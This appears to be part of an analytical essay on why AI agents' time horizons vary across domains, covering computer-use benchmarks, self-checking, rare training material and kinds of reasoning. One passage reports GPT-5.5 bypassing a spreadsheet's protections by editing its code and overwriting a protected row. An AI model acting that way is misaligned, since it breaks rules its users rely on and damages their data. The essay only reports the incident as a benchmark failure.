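A 20-minute horizon for computer use would have been about 1/36 of the 12 hours METR measured on software for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The true gap may be smaller, because a careful person might also miss one of 27 checks. It may also have narrowed since June. Cross (2026) reported August scores of 73% for an agent called Sai and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*. If 73% is a strict score, the implied horizon rose to about five hours in two months. If it includes partial credit, the gain over June's 54.8% was much smaller.

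### Weak perception and poor tools

One explanation for the gap is that models read screens poorly and control the mouse imprecisely. METR notes that the original OSWorld paper attributed 75% of failed examples to inaccurate clicks. If these problems were the main cause, most of the gap should disappear when a model receives the screen's contents as text.

WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, comes close to testing this. Its agents can read a page's underlying text, including the names of buttons and links, so they don't have to interpret a picture. Their horizon in 2025 was still about 50 times shorter than in other domains. Models that performed poorly at computer use could also answer well over half of the questions about hour-long videos. Weak perception alone therefore can't explain the 2025 gap.

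Trouble operating the screen explains little of what went wrong on OSWorld 2.0. XLANG Lab found that agents handled individual clicks and commands well. They scored lowest when they had to work out unstated information, track many items, reconcile conflicting instructions or notice changes. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, which largely avoid the screen, but completed about one task in eight.

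Some tasks are hard because of the medium, though. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent books travel on a site where an advertisement keeps moving. A person can close it easily. The agent correctly locates the close button in a screenshot, but the advertisement has moved by the time its click arrives.

This step should become trivial in text, because a text version of the page would list the close button by name and the agent could activate it wherever it was. Faster screenshots and clicks might also solve the problem without any change to the model's reasoning. But only 6 of the 108 tasks involve a continuously changing screen, so this kind of difficulty can't explain most failures.

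A purchase-order task in the same benchmark would probably stay hard as text, because the difficult part is already text. While the agent handles one request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later message changes the budget and the choice of vendors. Claude Opus 4.7 missed a colleague's approval. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Editing the code directly removed the need to click accurately but also made it easier to break a rule that the spreadsheet program would normally enforce.

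Better tools can raise scores a lot on some benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness (the software that connects a model to a task) and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On OSWorld 2.0, letting Claude Opus 4.7 send several actions at once raised its strict score from 13.9% to 18.2%, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about two points. If better tools raised a model's score on the same computer-use tasks by as much as they did on ARC-AGI-3, that would show that tools cause much of the gap in computer use.

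### More training data in some fields

Models may also do better in fields with more training data. The internet has enormous amounts of code and mathematics but far fewer detailed records of people operating desktop software. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, attributes models' skill at hacking partly to how much they know about the field. He also thinks good judgment comes mainly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, or from practice in the field itself, and that it transfers poorly between fields.

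Chess suggests that a field's structure can matter more than its training data in determining AI time horizons. Epoch AI describes an estimate by Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs of the early 1990s would already have had horizons of hours or days. Those programs mostly searched through possible moves under fixed rules and learned little from recorded games. The estimate depends on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to human time.

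Tesla collects driving data from a large fleet, yet its self-driving software improved slowly on METR's measure. This is weak evidence against blaming a shortage of data, because the software isn't a general language model and driving requires much higher reliability than a benchmark task. A better test would be to train copies of one model on different amounts of computer-use data, keeping the tools and tasks the same. If large increases in data barely improved the results, a shortage of data would be a poor explanation for the gap.

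### Cheap automatic checking

Greenblatt puts more weight on how easily an agent can check its work. On software tasks that need no new ideas and can be verified easily and with few resources, he estimates that models' 50% horizon is around 20 times longer than on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of about 4. As of March 2026, he put the horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years, though he thought the length of task that models complete 90% of the time was much shorter.

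Work that is easy to check can help a model both in training and in use. During training, a company can let the model attempt a task many times, score each attempt automatically and reinforce what worked, which is a form of reinforcement learning. When the trained model works on a project, it can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat. It can make many mistakes and still finish, as long as the tests reveal them.

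Greenblatt thinks the second stage matters more. He sees a large gap between tasks an agent can check for itself and tasks only its trainers can check, and a much smaller gap between those and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. This could explain why computer use lags. Automatic checks make up almost 90% of the scoring on OSWorld 2.0, so companies could train on similar tasks, but an agent filing an expense claim can't run those checks before it submits.

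His evidence comes partly from his own trials, in which he set agents to work on two easily checked software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, with low-quality code. On an AI research problem that was also easy to check, they made only a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress. They had trouble finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, so easy checking isn't enough when a task needs a new idea.

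MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, provides more systematic evidence. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original program on any input, read its documentation and test its own version against sample cases as often as it likes. On average, about a third of the tests used for the final score are hidden, so an agent can't pass by memorising the sample answers.

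Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The rebuilt program passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same work. At 40 hours a week, that is about 7 to 57 times the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's suite, a range that includes Greenblatt's factor of 20. But one success with an estimated human time can't establish a 50% horizon. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56% and that every model failed the most complex programs.

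METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on its own suite because the tasks come with a precise specification that agents can check their work against, or because AI companies already train on similar tasks. MirrorCode results alone don't show how much each explanation contributes. Rebuilding a program is also easy to divide into small pieces, which would help agents even without good tests. The original code may also have been in the models' training data. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs with no sign of memorisation and failed on others they seemed to have memorised, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of their success.

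Results on judgment tasks fit the checking explanation. In METR's November update, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has a quick test that an agent could use to check its answer. But both also need knowledge and taste that models may lack for reasons unrelated to checking.

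Competition mathematics is harder to reconcile with Greenblatt's emphasis on self-checking. Models taking the AIME can't look up the answers, yet in 2025 their time horizons on it and on software tasks were similar. The reason may be that trainers can check the answers automatically, since METR points out that companies can turn any automatically graded task into training material.

Researchers could test whether an agent's ability to check its own work explains the difference between the domains. They could let agents on OSWorld 2.0 see how many checks their work passes before they submit it, and take the sample tests away from agents on MirrorCode. If completion rates hardly changed on either benchmark, the ability to check work would not explain the difference. A large rise on OSWorld 2.0 would mean that agents can already do much of the work but can't tell when they've made a mistake.

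## Obscurity: how rare a task is in what the model has learned from

Even within one field, some tasks are far rarer than others in the text a model learned from. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which encode a message by moving every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 76% of sentences correctly with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A person who can undo one shift can undo the other in about the same time. But a shift of three is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and web pages rarely illustrate a shift of two.

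Newer models have narrowed many gaps like this one by writing out their reasoning, searching for facts and running code. Rare material still lowers their scores on harder tests, and how much depends on what is rare.

### Four kinds of obscurity

A task can be obscure because the exact item is new, because it depends on rare facts, because people seldom ask for that kind of task, or because it comes in an unusual format. Each can occur without the others:

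| What is rare | Example | What is familiar |
|---|---|---|
| The exact item | A newly written multiplication, such as 48,317 × 6,092 | Multiplication, the facts it needs and the way it is written |
| The facts | A question from an old online quiz about who directed a little-known film | Quiz questions in plain English |
| The kind of task | A textbook exercise that shifts a well-known sentence by two letters | The sentence and the alphabet |
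| The format | A standard sorting program, published with gibberish for its variable names | The method of sorting and the request to explain it |

The last three examples come from published material, so a model may have seen the exact item.

A model can answer an item from memory if its training data included the solution. Suppose a puzzle takes a baseliner an hour, but the model trained on a website that contains both the puzzle and its solution. The model then only has to recall a few lines, though the human completion time is still an hour. A benchmark full of such items makes hour-long tasks look easier for models than new tasks of the same kind would be. Evaluators can check for this by writing new items, or by changing old ones so that the remembered answer is wrong.

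Real tasks often combine several kinds of obscurity. Work in a rarely used programming language, for example, involves unfamiliar notation, little-known libraries and few worked examples, so a low score wouldn't show which of these made the task hard. An obscure task doesn't always require a new idea either. Shifting letters by two is less common than shifting them by three, but it follows the same rule.

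### Why rare material is harder for a model

During pretraining, a model predicts the next word of a passage, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make the actual word more likely. A fact that appears in 10,000 documents prompts thousands of these adjustments, while a fact that appears once prompts very few, and later training on other text can weaken them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes knowledge in web text as following a steep power law, in which a small share appears very often and most appears infrequently.

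Procedures probably work similarly. A model trained on many ciphers that shift each letter by three places may have learned which letter replaces which, but those replacements are wrong for a shift of two. Counting back through the alphabet would work for any shift, but predicting the training examples rarely required that general rule.

A model also tends to produce common text even when the right answer is uncommon. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability:

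P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right measures how well an answer fits the input, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. Only one sentence fits a given cipher text, so in principle it shouldn't matter how common that sentence is. But a model's estimate of the fit is imperfect. If the estimate is 10 times higher for the right sentence, but a wrong sentence is 50 times more common, the product is 5 times higher for the wrong sentence.

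GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent English that had little to do with the message. It decoded one message, encoded with a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." McCoy and colleagues suggest only that a system trained on prediction should behave somewhat as if it calculated the two terms separately, not that it actually does so.

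People also remember common things better than obscure ones, but a person who doesn't know where a minor poet was born can usually look it up in a minute. An obscure fact therefore adds little to a task's human completion time, as long as it is written down where people can find it. However, needing that fact can make a model without a search tool likely to fail a task it would otherwise probably complete.

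### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy depends on the number of times a fact appeared in its training data. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

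The document counts are rough. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Such errors would usually make the link between frequency and accuracy look weaker than it is.

Questions about rare facts might also be harder in some other way. To check, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how accurately people answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and found that they did best on the rarest facts. They then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents. This is good evidence that frequency itself affects what a model can recall.

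In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used a measure of rarity that is easier to obtain, the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. They wrote 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to almost unknown. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did much better only on popular subjects. Popularity mattered less where models could guess, for instance when a person's name suggested a nationality.

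The two studies differ on how much model size helps. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models did steadily better on rare facts, but improved so slowly that a model would need between a quadrillion and a quintillion parameters to match people, thousands to millions of times as many as BLOOM has. Mallen and colleagues found that larger models did almost no better on the least popular subjects. Both results suggest that increasing size alone is impractical as a solution.

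The scores are out of date, since current models are far stronger than those of 2022. But reasoning for longer doesn't remove the obstacle. It can help a model rule out candidates or retrieve a fact it has stored only weakly, but it can't produce an arbitrary fact that the model never stored.

Giving the model the right text works much better. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied a paragraph containing the answer, models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. Mallen and colleagues found that a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a search tool beat GPT-3 without one on the 4,000 least popular questions. But search found the right documents slightly less often for rare facts, and on popular subjects it sometimes led large models to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have been correct.

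Rare subjects could also make reasoning harder, even when the question isn't a test of recall. *CoLoTa* (2025) tests this with commonsense questions about little-known subjects. *SynthWorlds* separates reasoning from recall more strictly, using two sets of documents with the same structure. One set describes the real world and the other an invented one, so knowledge from training helps a model only with the first.

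### Rare versions of common tasks

McCoy and colleagues compared common and rare versions of several simple tasks. These are GPT-4's scores in 2023:

| Task | Common version | Score | Comparison version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of three | 76% | Shift of two | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letter of each word | 76% | Second letter of each word | 3% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
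| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the rare one has no special use. Sorting numbers is a control for sorting words. In a large collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order were about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order were about equally common. GPT-4 likewise scored higher at sorting words alphabetically than in reverse, but about the same at sorting numbers in ascending and descending order.

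Some of these gaps may partly reflect ordinary difficulty, since people are probably slower at sorting words backwards too. But ordinary difficulty can't explain why a shift of two was so much harder than a shift of three. If METR's typical slope of 0.6 applied here, the drop from 76% to 2% would match the effect of making the task take a person more than 300 times as long.

GPT-4 also scored lower when the correct answer was an unlikely sequence of words. With a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but 13% of sentences whose words were in an unlikely order. It correctly reversed a list of words 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence, and 53% when the result was improbable.

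In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. For example, they asked models to add in base 9, where 45 + 36 is 82, to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and to work with a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. They also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that a model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 and three other models usually did better than chance under the altered rules, but consistently worse than under the normal ones.

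Some of these rules are not rare in themselves. Several programming languages number items from 1, and base 16 is common in computing. But in all the altered tasks, a strong habit leads to the wrong answer. A model may therefore fail because it has had little practice with the new rule, or because it reverts to the old one.

Both experiments mostly used older models that wrote out little reasoning before they answered. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their study with o1-preview, an early version of o1 that reasons at length before answering. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, o1-preview scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters.

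Near-perfect scores can hide differences, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word to be sorted began with the letter i, o1-preview did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the hidden sentence was improbable, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Reasoning had removed much of the gap in accuracy between common and rare versions of tasks, but o1-preview produced far more text while reasoning about the rare versions of the acronym and cipher tasks, even where its accuracy was the same.

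Reasoning did less to reduce the bias towards common answers. On the cipher task, o1-preview scored 92% on the most probable sentences and 47% on the least probable. This 45-point gap is no smaller than GPT-4's 38-point gap, although o1-preview scored much higher on both sets of sentences.

Models seem to struggle with rare ciphers more because they lack a habitual method than because they lack the ability to solve them. The method in *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which gives a model a written strategy for the task, helped most with uncommon letter shifts. One likely reason is that the strategy explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded a message correctly after writing out how each letter changes, but got the encoding wrong when it answered directly.

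The nearest later evidence on altered rules comes from *KOR-Bench*, which tests models on newly described rules, including ciphers and counterfactual situations. GPT-4o scored 58% on it and o1-preview scored 73%. Reasoning models are clearly better at following unfamiliar rules, but a total score can't show how many of the remaining errors come from the unfamiliarity, because that requires comparing matched familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same problem.

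### Disguised languages

Linguistics Olympiads, puzzle competitions for school students, provide good material for matched versions. A typical problem gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the student has to work out the grammar and translate new sentences. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) explains that organisers usually choose languages with few resources so that no contestant has the advantage of knowing one. This precaution works less well for a model, which may have learned some of the language from its training data.

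Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *LingOly-TOO* by disguising the languages. They swapped letters in 82 problems from the UK competition, using rules that kept every step of the solution. In Turkish, for instance, a suffix meaning "without" can be -siz, -suz, -süz or -sız, depending on the vowel before it. A random swap would hide that pattern, so the researchers kept together the vowels that take the same form of the suffix. They made up to six disguised versions of each problem, and two former medallists in the international competition confirmed that a sample could still be solved in the same way.

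The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but no model scored above 48% on the disguised ones. At a slope of 0.6, that drop is equivalent to making a task about 1.7 times as long. It is small compared with GPT-4's drop on ciphers, but it affected the strongest reasoning models in the study, including GPT-5.

A disguise might make a problem harder for anyone, since strange spellings are awkward to read. Khouja and colleagues tested this by giving 172 people either an original or a disguised version of one of six fairly easy problems. People scored 5.7 points lower on the disguised versions. On the same six problems, the average model scored 8.6 points lower, but reasoning models scored only 5.8 points lower. The whole drop for reasoning models on these problems could therefore come from odd spelling making them harder to read, as it does for people. Without human scores on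 the other 76 problems, we can't tell how much of the 11-point drop on the full set is specific to models.

Results on the harder problems do suggest that models were using what they knew of the languages. On these, disguising the language lowered scores more for languages with more speakers, which generally have more text online. Some of the largest drops were for Japanese, Finnish and Italian. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, sometimes by translating into Welsh, but only 2% of the disguised ones.

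The models might instead have remembered the published answers. To test this, Khouja and colleagues obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online. Disguising these problems lowered scores by a similar amount. Five problems are a small sample, but no model could have memorised them, so knowledge of the languages probably explains much of the drop.

Another possible explanation is that models read text in chunks of several letters, and a disguise breaks up the familiar chunks. The researchers made one model read every letter separately, which should have made it process the original and disguised versions more similarly. Neither score improved. But that model solved under 9% of the problems in any form, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models.

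Models also answered the same question inconsistently across disguises. GPT-5's score fell from 48% to 29% when only the worst result among the versions of each question counted. Some of this drop would happen even if the disguises were equally hard, because the worst of several attempts is usually below average.

### Disguised code

Programmers sometimes disguise code deliberately to stop others from copying it. In June 2026, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared seven small language models with 50 computer science students from an earlier experiment. Each had to read a function of fewer than 15 lines and predict its exact output. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the students and the two strongest models:

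| Version of the code | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 63.8% | 45.0% |
| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 64.2% | 44.0% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% |
| Rearranged order of steps | 34.2% | 57.0% | 37.6% |
| Meaningless names and rearranged steps | 31.1% | 56.2% | 33.0% |

Replacing helpful names with meaningless ones made the code look less like the training data but had almost no effect on either model. Misleading names lowered each model's score by 11 or 12 points and the students' by only 2.5. Familiar words in the wrong place hurt the models more than unfamiliar names did, which fits the idea that altered rules are hard partly because they trigger the wrong habit. The effect also depended on the programming language. Misleading names lowered the stronger model's score by 20 points in JavaScript but only 5 in Python.

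Rearranging the steps lowered scores for students and models by similar amounts, about 6 or 7 points. But this tests more than familiarity, because the rearranged code uses an extra variable or helper functions to control which part runs next, and anyone predicting the output has to keep track of them. Le and colleagues found that accuracy fell further as this control code became more complex, which suggests that the extra tracking, and not only the code's strange appearance, lowered scores.

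The students' lower scores don't mean they were worse programmers, because the models' scores are averages over many prompts, some of which restricted how much the models could write. The five other models scored too low for the disguises to make much difference. All seven models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the leading models of 2026 are much more capable. Students also took longer once the names became meaningless, so human completion time would capture part of this difficulty.

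### Search, long reasoning and code

Defenders of human completion time can reply that these experiments mostly tested models without the tools that people and agents normally have. An agent with a search engine can look up an obscure director as a person would. An agent that can run Python can write a short program to decode a shift of any size. Such programs are common in training data, so it no longer matters that shifts of two are rare. McCoy and colleagues themselves suggested running code as one way to avoid models' bias towards common text.

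This reply is convincing for much of what the early experiments measured. METR's agents work with tools, so GPT-4's 2% on a cipher is very weak evidence of how obscurity affects the agents' time horizons. Long reasoning has also removed most of the gap on simple tasks, and on the easier disguised languages it cut the loss to about the same as people's.

Tools help less when nobody has published the missing information. A search engine won't find a company's informal rules for its own code, for example. An employee who already knows those rules has context that an agent lacks. Even with tools, a model has to interpret unusual notation itself, and it has to notice that its usual method is wrong before it will look for another.

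Few tasks come with a count of how often something similar appeared in the training data, and AI companies rarely publish that data. For ordinary work, evaluators have to estimate rarity from substitutes such as page views, the number of people who speak a language, or a person's rating of how atypical the task is. These substitutes show that rare material is harder on average, but they are poor at predicting whether a particular task will be hard.

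### The historical ciphers of 2026

In autumn 2026, people began using general-purpose models to read old coded documents that nobody had fully deciphered. The best-known is an 1809 military briefing to Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal. The model transcribed the symbols and broke the code in about six hours.

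There have been other successes. The Straits Times' *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that amateur and professional codebreakers call AI a turning point. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. Three years earlier, GPT-4 usually failed to decode text in which each letter had been shifted two places in the alphabet, even when the prompt gave the size of the shift.

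The content of these documents was obscure. Their messages and keys were unknown, so a model couldn't have memorised the solutions. But books and websites explain at length how to attack the ciphers that armies and diplomats used in past centuries. The codebreaker counts how often each symbol appears, guesses likely words, tries a key and revises it. Unless a document used a system that nobody had described, the model was applying well-known methods.

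The successes therefore show that a current model can solve a new item whose content is unknown. They are weaker evidence about how models handle rare kinds of task. A cipher built on a newly invented principle would be a better test of that, especially if its designer kept the solution secret until the model had answered.

Ciphers also suit models for reasons unrelated to obscurity. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and attributed this to AI being good at searching and testing. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) similarly expects models to do best on historical problems that experts have already identified, with digitised sources and answers that can be clearly proved or disproved. A long coded letter meets these conditions well, because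 a wrong key almost never turns pages of symbols into sensible French.

The solution to a short cipher is harder to check, since several keys may produce readable text. The cipher in Schneier's post is two lines long, and a reader replied with a link to a claimed refutation, so the solution is best treated as disputed. A model's tendency to produce common text is also most likely to mislead on short ciphers, because a fluent sentence can look like a solution, as GPT-4's apocalypse answer did.

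The Marmont letter went 217 years without a full reading, but that figure doesn't measure human completion time, because few people may have tried and nobody worked on it for most of that period. The News International points out that transcribing such a document and breaking its code are normally jobs for different specialists. Few people have both skills, but plenty has been published on each, so the task may have been fairly familiar to the model even though it was obscure for people.

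## Type of reasoning: known steps, long calculation and new ideas

Two tasks can take people the same time and use equally familiar material, yet need different kinds of reasoning. In 2025, language models were good at applying methods they had learned but showed little sign of finding new ones. By the end of 2026, they had settled several famous open problems in mathematics with ideas that nobody had published. So a general inability to have new ideas can't be why models fail at hard tasks. They are still bad at judging which research proposals are better, though this requires no new idea.

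### Six kinds of reasoning

| Kind of reasoning | Example | What can make it hard for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Stating the formula for the volume of a sphere | The fact was too rare in training for the model to store it |
| Applying known steps | Solving a quadratic equation | The model picks the wrong method or slips on a step |
| Long exact calculation | Expanding an expression into thousands of terms | Small error rates add up |
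| Search | Filling in a Sudoku grid | A wrong choice may look fine until much later |
| Spatial reasoning | Matching furniture parts to the drawings in a manual | The model misreads the picture or can't track the shapes |
| Finding an approach | Proving a statement that no standard method reaches | Nothing indicates which direction is promising |

Most real tasks mix several types of reasoning. Fixing a bug may involve recalling how a library behaves, searching for the faulty line and applying a standard repair.

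Two solvers can also use different kinds of reasoning on the same task. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes a 2025 contest problem in which the solver has to find where a parabola crosses a copy of itself rotated by 60 degrees. Most models worked out an equation for the rotated curve, substituted one equation into the other and solved the resulting fourth-degree equation. A person can notice that the rotation has the same effect here as a reflection in a certain line, which leaves only a quadratic to solve. Human completion time measures how long the task takes with the method people use, which may differ from the model's method.

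### New ideas and obscure facts

An idea is new to the solver if the solver has to work it out, even if someone else has already published it, and new to the world if nobody has had it before. A solver who can remember an obscure fact or look it up doesn't have to invent anything.

One solver may recall an obscure fact to solve a problem that another can solve only with a new idea. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of 350 problems from advanced undergraduate to research level, includes a sample question about a procedure for partly sorting a list. Solving it requires a formula that Colin Defant published in 2020, which the solver can either recognise as relevant or derive again. Deep Think, a Google model that reasons at length, sometimes recalled the formula, though it credited the wrong paper. At other times it calculated the answer for short lists and guessed the pattern.

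Experts can't always tell which problems need an original idea. One FrontierMath contributor believed a formula in his problem appeared nowhere in the literature, until a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. School competitions aim to avoid specialist knowledge, but even there a niche journal article may contain the trick contestants are supposed to discover. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* therefore recommends reading a model's solution before crediting the model with creativity.

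### Two problems that each take two hours

Suppose an expert needs two hours for each of two mathematics problems. The first is routine algebra, with 240 steps of 30 seconds each. On the second, the expert is stuck for 110 minutes, then has one insight and writes out the proof in ten minutes. The human completion time is the same, but either problem could be easier for a model.

Success on the algebra depends on the model's accuracy at each step. A model that gets 99% of steps right would finish without a mistake only 9% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right would succeed 79% of the time. If the model can have a program do the algebra, the problem may become trivial.

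The second problem takes only ten minutes for anyone who knows the trick, and a model trained on most of the mathematical literature may well have learned it. The model in the first section's table, with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, has a predicted success rate of 65% on a two-hour task and 94% on a ten-minute one.

A model that doesn't know the key insight can try many approaches. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of finding it, a hundred attempts have an 87% chance of finding it at least once, although the model must still recognise which attempt is right. If the chance is close to zero, more attempts hardly help. In 2025, Epoch AI ran o4-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, 100 times on one Olympiad problem, and the model failed every time.

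Giving a model a hint can show whether it lacked the idea or couldn't carry it out. In 2024, AlphaProof, a Google system that writes proofs in a formal language, solved a medium-difficulty Olympiad problem by finding the necessary trick. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO* reports that o4-mini-high could also solve the problem, at least informally, when given the trick as a hint. Finding the trick must therefore have been a large part of the difficulty.

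Human times are also less reliable for the second problem. One expert might see the trick in five minutes, while an equally good one might never see it. METR times only successful attempts, so its figure for such a problem would depend heavily on who saw the trick and how long the others kept trying.

### Long exact calculation

In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude completed a calculation in theoretical physics that had been too large for anyone to finish. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026), a former physicist, explains why he had challenged AI companies to solve this kind of problem. He wanted one that researchers knew how to solve in principle but that required too much computation. He thought this would be a firmer test than a mathematical discovery, since nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it.

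The calculation gives a scattering amplitude, which physicists use to predict how particles behave when they collide. They approach the exact answer by adding corrections called loops, and the work grows exponentially with the number of loops. In a simplified theory that physicists use to test methods, a team led by Lance Dixon had extended the calculation from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023.

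Claude completed a nine-loop scattering amplitude calculation in a few days (张, 2026, *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*). The researchers gave it a single prompt and then asked only for progress reports every few hours. It used the "bootstrap" method that Dixon and others had developed, which starts with a large set of candidate functions and eliminates those that break physical laws. It did the calculation by two independent routes, which cost $1,000 to $2,000 each, and the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients all agreed. Dixon then verified the result independently.

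The second route mattered because the calculation was so long. If each of 100,000 coefficients had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong, there would be a 63% chance of at least one error. The result is strong evidence that a model can apply a known method much further than people have, but we can learn little from it about new ideas because Claude didn't have to invent the method.

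Other physicists have also found that exact calculation suits current models. Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*, describes how he stopped pushing Claude towards his own problems and looked for ones that matched its strengths. This led him to build a toolkit for exact calculations, which Claude connected to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were technically correct but at first scientifically unremarkable, and Schwartz needed experts in each field to steer the work towards questions they cared about.

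### Counting, copying and Sudoku

Models can fail at much simpler exact work. In May 2026, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested 23 models on eight chores that economists use to measure how hard people work in experiments. Each model saw a screenshot of the task and attempted it 20 times, and only exact answers counted. These are the averages over all 23 models:

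| Task | What the solver does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Number pairs | Finds the two numbers in a grid of 16 that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decoding | Uses a key to turn seven digits into letters | 94.1% |
| Sequences | Predicts the next number | 90.0% |
| Distorted text | Copies 12 letters and digits from a warped image | 77.4% |
| String entry | Copies nine special characters, including spaces | 37.0% |
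| Counting | Counts the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
| Sudoku | Completes a 6 × 6 grid | 25.0% |

Belotti and colleagues point out that economists have traditionally regarded addition as more demanding than counting, whereas counting is harder for models. The researchers didn't time people on the tasks, so we can't calculate how far the models' results differ from what human completion time would predict.

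They give a different explanation for each of the three hardest tasks. Sudoku requires satisfying rules for rows, columns and boxes at the same time. Language models are known to struggle with counting many items because of the way they process text. In string entry, models tend to alter or tidy up unusual characters without mentioning it, and a near match scores nothing.

The Sudoku explanation is about backtracking, which is more specific than a general weakness at search. Models almost always found the matching pair of numbers, even though a solver has to consider up to 120 pairs, but each pair is right or wrong by itself. In Sudoku, a digit that looks fine now can make the grid impossible ten moves later, so the solver has to go back and try another.

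The test conditions could also account for many of the failures. Each response was limited to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the model's reasoning, and anything longer counted as wrong. A model working through a Sudoku by trial and error could easily exceed that limit. Models could also misread the screenshot. A model that counted perfectly but misread 1% of the digits would read all 150 digits in a table correctly only 22% of the time.

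The averages also include small, cheap models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% on counting and 75% on string entry, and GPT-5.2 scored 85% on Sudoku, so none of the three tasks is beyond language models. To find out how much of the remaining difficulty comes from reasoning, researchers could give models the same grids as text, with a much higher length limit. They could then let the models run code, which would make counting and Sudoku easy for any model that had copied the grid correctly.

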